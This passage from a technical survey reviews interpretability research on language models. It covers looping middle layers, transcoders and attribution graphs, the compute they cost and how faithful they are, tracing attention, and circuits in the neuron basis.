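Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models of up to 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. Several of the changes in score are too small to support a general rule, and only two of the models are in the larger group. The scoring program mostly checked only whether the expected answer appeared somewhere in the text. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model beat both larger Qwen models, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on how a model words its answers.

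### Gentler loops in the middle layers

Researchers usually call this kind of repetition "looping". In their 2026 studies, they mostly favoured looping the middle layers, but found that a plain second pass is often harmful.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, swept the blocks of Gemma-2-2B on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. When they ran the block three times, every choice of block lowered accuracy. They suspected that repeated passes push the residual stream outside the range that later layers can handle, so they averaged the states after each pass:

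ĥ_t = (h_0 + h_1 + ... + h_t) / (t + 1),

where h_0 is the state from the ordinary run and h_t is the state after loop t. With averaging, the best block was layers 10 to 13, and the best blocks in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were also at roughly 40 to 60 per cent of depth.

The gains were small. Accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 68.75 to 69.53 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, and Lys and colleagues had used this same test to choose the block. On other tests, the Gemma models usually gained a little and Llama-3-8B gave mixed results. Adding random noise of the same size as the loop's effect generally did worse than looping, so the direction of the change seems to matter, though most of these differences are also within the margin of error.

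Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, divide the normal change into smaller steps. If g(x) is the state after the block has processed x, each of K steps is

x_new = x + (1/K)(g(x) − x).

With K = 2, the block runs twice but adds only half of its usual change each time. The result is then blended with the output of a single ordinary pass. Such a loop calculates roughly the same change in finer steps, rather than giving the model a full second round of computation.

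The best blocks were centred at about 45 to 60 per cent of the model's depth. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, looping the middle four layers raised average accuracy on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, while looping six lowered it by 0.82 and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. The largest gain Chen and colleagues report is 2.6 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Their experiments, which used full benchmarks instead of 32 questions, took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

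A plain repeat can still help a little. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, swept the blocks of Qwen3-8B on part of MMLU-Pro without averaging. The best block was layers 18 to 22, and running it twice improved accuracy.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, chose where to place loops without using test questions. They scored 2,016 loop settings for Qwen3-8B by how well the looped model predicted held-out text, so the model did not have to write any answers. This score can be misleading because a trained model is often overconfident, and a loop can improve its predictions just by making them less certain. In Qwen3-1.7B, the loop with the lowest ordinary perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, reduced perplexity by 17.1 per cent, but softening the unmodified model's probabilities reduced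 it by 27.4 per cent. The loop also lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 68.2 to 59.2 per cent. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore compared each candidate at its own best level of confidence.

By this measure, the best loops in the Qwen3 models were centred about 47 per cent of the way through the layers. In Qwen3-8B, a seven-layer loop ruined the model if it started in the first seven layers, improved it if it started between layers 8 and 16, and made no difference or did harm if it started later. The gentler steps were essential even for a well-placed block, since an ordinary second pass through the same seven layers lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.3 to 54.0 per cent.

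The pattern did not hold in the newer Qwen3.5 base models, where the same search selected a block at the very start of the network. Loops that began at layers 13 to 20 made these models' predictions worse than using no loop.

| Study | Model (layers) | Best block | Relative depth | Extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnhkng | Qwen3.5-27B (64) | 26–33 | 41–52% | plain |
| Austin's Nerdy Things | Qwen3-4B (36) | 14–35 | 39–97% | plain |
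| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | 18–22 | 50–61% | plain |
| Panuganti | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 3–5 | 11–18% | plain |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B (26) | 10–13 | 38–50% | averaged |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (28) | 12–15 | 43–54% | smaller steps |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3-8B (36) | 13–19 | 36–53% | smaller steps |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3.5-4B base (32) | 1–8 | 3–25% | plain |

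The mid-depth result is fairly common but not universal. Some of the evidence for it comes from closely related Qwen models, and the block's location can change between two generations of the same family.

### Two tests for a loop

A higher score after looping does not show that the loop was a good use of compute. If a model with N layers repeats m of them, each token takes about (N + m)/N times as much computation. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so nine extra layer passes multiply the computation per token by about 45/36, or 1.25. The same computation could instead be used for longer answers, several attempts at each question or a larger model.

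Sukthanker and Cameron therefore set two tests. The equal-parameter test compares the looped model L with its unlooped twin U, which has had identical training:

Δ_param = accuracy(L) − accuracy(U).

The equal-compute test compares L with the most accurate unlooped alternative that uses no more inference compute:

Δ_FLOP = accuracy(L) − highest accuracy among alternatives with cost ≤ cost(L).

A loop is worthwhile only if both differences are positive. For a loop added to a finished model without training, the twin is the unmodified model. In Qwen3-8B, such a loop raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent (p = 0.06), and on MATH-500 from 76.0 to 76.6 per cent (p = 0.74). Neither gain is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Another loop, which slowed the model by an estimated factor of 1.74, gave significant gains on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.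 The larger Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the first looped model and scored 80.2 per cent on MATH-500, against 76.6 for the loop.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained loops into three Qwen3.5 base models while teaching them to reason. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, without and then with the loop.

| Model | Equal parameters | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2 → 48.3 (p < 0.001) | 45.1 → 48.0 (p < 0.001) |
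| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7 → 82.3 (p = 0.55) | 83.4 → 82.5 (p = 0.41) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 → 85.9 (p = 0.21) | 86.4 → 85.9 (p = 0.34) |

Only the 0.8-billion-parameter model passed both tests. Part of its gain from looping came from finishing answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit. A rule that makes the model stop reasoning and answer just before the limit, which adds no compute, raised the unlooped version from 44 to 54 per cent, above the looped version without the rule. When both versions used the rule, the looped one still scored higher at equal compute, with 57.3 per cent against 54.8.

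On harder maths and science tests, the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model had room to improve, but the loop changed its scores by less than a point. Easy questions therefore don't explain why the larger models failed. Sukthanker and Cameron trained these loops on at most half a billion tokens, while the successful conversions they cite used tens of billions, so their results provide little evidence about models trained to loop from the start.

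### Is a useful block a circuit?

These results cast doubt on the idea that a second pass gives a mid-sized model another round of reasoning. Even a large, reliable gain would not show that a block is a circuit. Repeating layers does not test whether they are necessary, because it leaves their contribution in place and adds more. In Qwen3-8B, looping the first seven layers ruins the model, which shows only that those layers cannot process their own output, not that they are unimportant.

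The rival explanation is that the middle layers represent information in a similar format. If the output of layer 33 is much like the input layer 26 normally receives, the model can return to layer 26 without breaking down, even if the layers in between do many unrelated jobs. dnhkng makes this argument himself. He ran a factual sentence, a line of poetry and their Chinese translations through Qwen3.5-27B. From about layer 10 to layer 50, the model represented sentences with the same meaning more similarly than sentences in the same language. He used only four sentences, but the blocks that did best on the larger tests all fall within this range.

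In a more systematic study, Westerhoff and colleagues compared the token predictions that could be read from each layer of Qwen3-8B and found sharp changes around layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed whether the model repeated or skipped blocks that crossed the boundary at layer 6. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that the redundancy that makes a middle layer safe to delete also makes it safe to run again. If they are right, a sweep mostly finds layers that tolerate interference, which may be the layers a given behaviour depends on least.

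Training can change this tolerance. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that started shallow and grew deeper during training by duplicating their middle layers. Repeating a four-layer middle block raised the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two, although they had never been trained with loops, but it rarely helped the ordinary models. A block's response to repetition may therefore depend on whether the model was grown during training, as well as on what the block's layers compute.

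A shared format explains why repeating a block does little harm, but not why it sometimes helps. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that repeating mostly makes small adjustments to answers the model had nearly reached. In a wider search that could skip or repeat different blocks for each maths question, wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as wrong answers unrelated to it. In five of their six models, no single change helped the model solve clearly more questions overall, but different changes helped it solve different questions. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, a single change did raise the total, because it made the model answer before a 50-token limit cut it off.

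This variety is hard to explain if the model has one central reasoning block. For each model and level of difficulty, the 100 most successful changes together solved 72 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 28 per cent for the unmodified model. That overstates the benefit, because a question counted as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right. In a fairer comparison, the five best changes solved 43 per cent and five random answers from the unmodified model solved 37 per cent.

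The shared-format account has exceptions too. In Qwen3-4B, the highest score came from sending the last layer's output back to layer 14, where the format should be quite different. That test used 32 questions, so the result may be noise. The early blocks chosen in the Qwen3.5 base models are also exceptions, and they are harder to dismiss as noise.

Even so, most of the evidence fits a shared format with small adjustments better than a set of indivisible circuits. A shared format allows single layers to help, and many different blocks to help with different questions. None of the repetition studies ran the experiment needed to show that layers 26 to 33 of Qwen3.5-27B form a unit for arithmetic, which is to exchange those layers' contributions between matched sums. The effect would need to be larger than for neighbouring blocks of the same size, and larger for arithmetic than for unrelated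 tasks.

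## Maps made of learned features

A layer block contains hundreds of components, and even a single MLP block can be too coarse a unit because it performs many functions. If Frank's search for the origin of refusal had included the MLP blocks and given the one in layer 16 a high score, the result would not have shown which of its functions mattered for refusal.

Studying neurons one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe an MLP block's work in terms of features, units that ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". (Neurons may still be a workable alternative, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing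 Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features closely match single neurons.)

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a network that imitates one MLP block. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, it takes the block's input x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc produces one number for each feature, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one output vector for each feature. If only two features are active, with values 3 and 1, the output ŷ is three times the first feature's vector plus the second's, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises the squared distance between ŷ and the real block's output y, while keeping the number of active features small.

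The two common choices for σ are JumpReLU, which keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers. McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" transcoders, which add a term W_skip x. This term computes the part of the block's output that is a linear function of its input, so no features are needed for that part.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often turns up as a new feature in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, reduced this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

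a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ),

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ.

Here a_ℓ lists the feature activations in layer ℓ, and W_dec,k→ℓ is the decoder matrix from layer k's features to layer ℓ's output. All layers have to train together because each reconstruction depends on features from earlier layers.

Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler maps than per-layer ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, one feeding the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. In the graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

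### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the model's output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with an 18-layer research model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the prompt, substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks, and record which features are active at each token.
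2. Calculate the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed error term.
3. Freeze every head's attention weights, and the divisors in the normalisation steps, at their values from this run.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

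After the third step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match also holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

Freezing makes every direct link between two features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

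A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w is how much the target's input rises for each unit of it. The weight w adds up all routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and w is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the target. If the only other edge contributes −0.5, the target's total input is 1.5, and its threshold then determines whether it becomes active.

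These direct effects are exact, unlike the estimates in attribution patching. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so a full graph needs about one pass for each active feature. Each token typically has around a hundred active features.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. With these shares in a table P, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

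B = P + P² + P³ + ... = (I − P)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40 per cent of the input to "DAG", that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence. The default settings keep the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

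Pruning also discards part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much remains using a completeness score, which is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features rather than from error terms or deleted nodes. For another acronym prompt, a 236-node graph scored 0.87 and the default 55-node graph scored 0.70.

In the "DAG" graph, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that favour its first letter in the right position. These feed "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, and then the output. The researchers labelled and grouped the features by hand, merging those with similar roles, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts. Most of the influence of "Analytics" passes through groups in layer 13 and beyond, past 70 per cent of the model's depth. A search confined to the middle layers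 would miss these groups, as well as the last heads of the IOI circuit.

### Testing the graph

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output until they multiplied its activation by −5.

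Arithmetic allows more specific predictions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By that logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

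The researchers keep attention frozen while they change the features, so such tests nearly always confirm a direct edge from A to B. Testing whether the change in B then affects C and the output is more informative.

In a broader check on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore better evidence for a link between nearby layers than for a long chain through the middle of a model.

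### What training costs

A cross-layer transcoder needs a lot of compute and memory, mainly because of its decoders. In a 36-layer model, features in the first layer need 36 decoder matrices, those in the second need 35, and so on. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 in total, which is 666 for this model, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders.

With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Qwen3-8B, and 16,384 features per layer, each matrix has about 67.1 million parameters.

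| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder matrices | 36 | 666 |
| Decoder parameters | 2.4 billion | 44.7 billion |
| Encoder parameters | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Total | 4.8 billion | 47.1 billion |

The cross-layer version is almost six times the size of the model it describes. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 94 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100 GPU, and training requires additional memory. An actual cross-layer transcoder, released for Qwen3-8B-Base by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Layer TopK*, is larger still. It has 32,768 features per layer, which comes to about 94 billion parameters.

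By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training the 47.1-billion-parameter example on a billion tokens therefore takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 160 hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute for larger feature sets on two Gemma 2 models, assuming the same efficiency.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
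|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, these runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. The second run takes 18 times as much compute, although its model is only about four and a half times as large. That model has more layers and wider vectors, and the run trains more features on three times as many tokens.

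These estimates are probably too low for most research groups. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports a training run on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. With 65,536 features per layer and 300 million tokens, the run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. This is nearly seven times the rule of thumb's estimate of about 20 H100-hours at half of peak speed.

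A group may also need several attempts, because with JumpReLU researchers can't predict how many features will be active at a given strength of the sparsity penalty. In Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU run, the number of active features stalled above the target, and 41 per cent of all features stopped activating. Their own method picks the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers for each token. Fixing the total avoids the search for a penalty and makes it easy to skip calculations for inactive features, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

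Training also requires a lot of storage, because it uses the inputs and outputs of every MLP block. For the Llama run, Draye and colleagues cut the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing them at lower precision and compressing them. The lower precision introduced an error of 12.5 per cent.

The largest public project is Gemma Scope 2, which covers the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is about 5,500 times the storage the Llama run needed before compression. These figures also include sparse autoencoders, related networks that break a vector into features and reconstruct the same vector from them.

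Even this project has cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder for the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers, would need 1,953 decoder matrices. According to McDougall and colleagues, code that skips inactive features makes compute grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows quadratically.

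Per-layer transcoders are the practical choice for most mid-sized models, but they are not necessarily more efficient than cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders trained with the same compute did as well or better, depending on the measure, because they needed fewer features in total.

### What public releases save

Anyone studying a model that already has public transcoders can skip this training. In May 2025, Anthropic released a free tool for making attribution graphs, along with a web interface on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain how the tool works and what it requires.

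The circuit-tracer library requires a supported model, transcoders for every MLP block in the model, and one GPU. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so by default the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. The free GPUs in Google Colab are enough to run it on Gemma-2-2B, and users can make attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia without programming.

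Hanna and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their list of public transcoders includes per-layer sets for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and cross-layer sets for Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, also lists per-layer sets for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer set for GPT-OSS-20B. The Gemma 3 sets work only in an experimental mode that is slower and uses more memory.

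Each graph takes a modest but not negligible amount of compute. By default, the tool includes at most 7,500 features and processes backward passes in batches of 256, so a large graph takes about 30 batches. The compute grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that users of the bigger models may prefer transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer to those with about 262,000. The larger sets allow a richer analysis but can make each graph require a very large amount of compute.

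Neither list includes Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B, the models that dnhkng and Nanda studied. A researcher working on those models would have to train new transcoders or find a set elsewhere. Even when transcoders are available, someone has to interpret the features and test the resulting circuit, which can take hours.

### How closely the features imitate the model

Even with a large training budget, a substitute model may not imitate the original closely. Ameisen and colleagues ran their substitute for the 18-layer model without error terms or frozen attention, using their largest transcoder, with 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50 per cent of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

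The choice of prompts can greatly affect how often a substitute model matches the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute for Qwen3-0.6B, made with per-layer transcoders, matched the original's top token 98.7 per cent of the time on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks. The model may have been much more certain of the next token on those prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders did worse than cross-layer ones on the same prompts, so the two figures don't show that per-layer transcoders are twice as accurate.

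Imitation also gets worse towards the middle of the model. Zhuo and colleagues measured the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²,

where E is the average over tokens and ȳ is the average MLP output. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the transcoder does no better than always giving the average. With the same number of active features in every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, FVU was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers and over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Their improved method assigned more features to the middle layers, but reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

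Those layers are at 42 to 53 per cent of depth, where many studies look for circuits. They also include the head that Frank identified as the start of refusal in Qwen3-8B. Some of the unexplained part may not affect the model's behaviour, but the map could miss more mechanisms in these layers than elsewhere.

In an attribution graph, the unexplained part appears as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced further back. This makes some graphs useless. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

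### Explaining where attention goes

Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap, because an attribution graph includes the information that heads move between tokens but not why they move it. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is the main question.

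This is a serious limitation for studying refusal. Frank's candidate gate is an attention head, so it would not be a node in an attribution graph. Its output would be part of the edges between features, and the graph would not show why the head attends to the sensitive word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this missing information. Before the softmax step, a head's attention score for a pair of tokens is

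score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where x_q is the residual stream at the token that is looking back, x_k is the residual stream at the earlier token, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms.

Here a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the later token, and a_j and v_j are those of a feature at the earlier one. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend from the later token to the earlier one.

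In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of where selected heads attend. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". Producing this change required suppressing the features in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few stop attending, much as they did in the IOI circuit.

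The method also has to identify which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can cross many layers. In Qwen3-8B, information can pass through any of 32 heads at each layer or stay in the residual stream. Over five layers, that gives 33⁵, or about 39 million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But links through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, which removes one of the main advantages of transcoders.

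The method explains raw attention scores better than it explains which token the head finally attends to. The softmax makes all earlier tokens compete for attention, so a full explanation must also cover why the head did not attend to other tokens. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, and tools for open models have been slower to include attention. Draye and colleagues still froze attention in 2026 and listed this as a limitation to fix. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes another approach and divides the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts.

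### Skipped steps in the middle

Cross-layer graphs are simpler because each feature can write to many layers, but this can also make them wrong. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might first compute "Texas" in one layer and then use it to compute "Austin" in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder could instead learn a single early feature that activates on Dallas in this kind of question and writes "Texas" to the earlier layer's output and "Austin" to the later layer's. It would reconstruct both outputs correctly, but the graph would show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin", with "Texas" as a side effect.

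Training can even reward this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for each active feature is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i),

where λ and c are constants, a_i is the feature's activation and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. For small values, tanh(z) is close to z. Two separate features with activations and decoder lengths of 1 therefore have a combined penalty proportional to 2. One feature that writes the same two vectors has a decoder length of √(1² + 1²), so its penalty is proportional to only 1.41. With TopK, the shortcut uses one of the available places instead of two.

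Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this themselves. On the Copenhagen prompt, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The simpler cross-layer graph did not show this reinforcement. If it happens in the model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

Shortcuts also require more features, because each combination of city and question needs its own, whereas a general "Texas" feature can serve many cities and many questions. Larger transcoders have more room for these shortcut features, and Ameisen and colleagues saw signs that faithfulness to the original model's responses fell slightly as the number of features increased.

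Evidence from open models suggests that skipping can happen but is not typical. Zhuo and colleagues' method gave layer 3 of Qwen3-8B-Base more features than its low reconstruction error seemed to require, and the last layer fewer than one per token on average. They connect this with Lange and colleagues' observation that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features each, so the transcoder had not moved all of the middle layers' work to the early layers.

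Hanna and colleagues also found the middle step of the Dallas example in Gemma-2-2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They reversed and amplified the "Texas" features, and added "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, and the probability of Austin fell from 44 to 9 per cent. The intervention was strong, with multipliers of −4 and 10, but the result supports the claim that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital.

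A researcher who suspects that a graph skips a step can test it in the same way. If suppressing "Texas" in the original model prevents the answer "Austin", a graph in which "Austin" does not depend on "Texas" must be wrong. Comparing the graph with one from per-layer transcoders can suggest which steps to test, since a per-layer feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. Researchers can also limit how far each feature writes. In a 36-layer model, restricting each feature to its own layer and the next four would rule out long jumps and reduce the number of decoder matrices from 666 to 170, although shorter steps could still be missing.

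Using per-layer transcoders would not be enough to make a graph trustworthy. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes in the original model about as well as cross-layer transcoders did. In the largest sets, the per-layer transcoders' errors grew slightly faster over several layers.

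## Reading a map, and attempts to make it cheaper

The features in a newly computed attribution graph are numbered but not labeled. Someone still has to work out what each feature responds to, which features do the same job, and whether the model really uses the path the graph shows. If a model already has public transcoders, reading the graph usually takes far longer than computing it.

### From a graph to an explanation

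The reader starts by labelling each feature, based on the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose scores its output vector raises. In a graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature might respond to Houston, the Alamo and the governor of Texas, so "Texas" would be a reasonable label. Another might respond to similar text but mainly raise the score of "Austin", so "say Austin" would be a better label for it.

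Next, the reader merges features that seem to do the same job. This can shrink a graph of 50 nodes to six or seven groups, with the link between two groups equal to the sum of the links between their members. Choosing which features to merge takes judgement. Merging a feature for Texan cities with one for Texan politicians is harmless here, but it could hide the mechanism if the question were about a governor.

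The reader uses the groups to form a hypothesis, for example that "Dallas" activates "Texas", which then combines with "capital" to activate "say Austin". The reader can test this by suppressing the "Texas" group. If the hypothesis is right, the model should favour "Austin" less but still name a capital. If it produces nonsense instead, the intervention has probably damaged something more general. When a prediction fails, the reader rechecks the labels or the nodes that pruning removed.

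Each graph covers only one prompt, so a general claim about how the model finds state capitals needs more graphs, for other cities and for differently worded questions.

### How long the reading takes

An experienced reader is commonly said to need about two hours per prompt, though this appears to be a rule of thumb rather than the result of a timing study. When Anthropic announced its circuit-tracing work in March 2025, it said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Neither figure separates the time spent on labelling from the time spent on interventions.

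Two hours is plausible for a small graph. The pruned graph for one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts had 55 nodes, and labelling them at two minutes each would take 110 minutes. The fuller version of the graph had 236 nodes and would take almost eight hours.

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an unsuccessful graph takes as long to read as a successful one, two hours of reading per prompt amounts to eight hours for each prompt understood.

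A study of 100 prompts would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is $12,000, about the same as the estimated cost of training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B. Each new behaviour needs new reading but no new training, although labels from earlier prompts make later prompts faster to read.

### Tracing neurons instead of features

One way to save money is to skip the transcoder and use the neurons that the model already has. In Llama and Qwen models, an MLP neuron computes

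a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a · w to the residual stream. Here x is the block's input, and g, u and w are vectors that stay fixed after training. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron adds the opposite of w. Some researchers therefore treat each neuron as having two "poles", one for each sign.

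In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons could replace learned features in Llama-3.1-8B on a subject-verb agreement task. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their average values and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

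Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller than in earlier work. The first was to measure each neuron's activation before the block mixes the neurons together. Earlier comparisons had used the block's output, where each number combines contributions from thousands of neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to score neurons with RelP, the modified backward pass described earlier, instead of integrated gradients. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten, and Arora and colleagues found that it was also the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark.

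With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons also eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, so the circuit was close to complete. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at the same circuit size. The result also held when the researchers scored neurons without paired sentences, which is useful for behaviours with no natural counterpart prompt.

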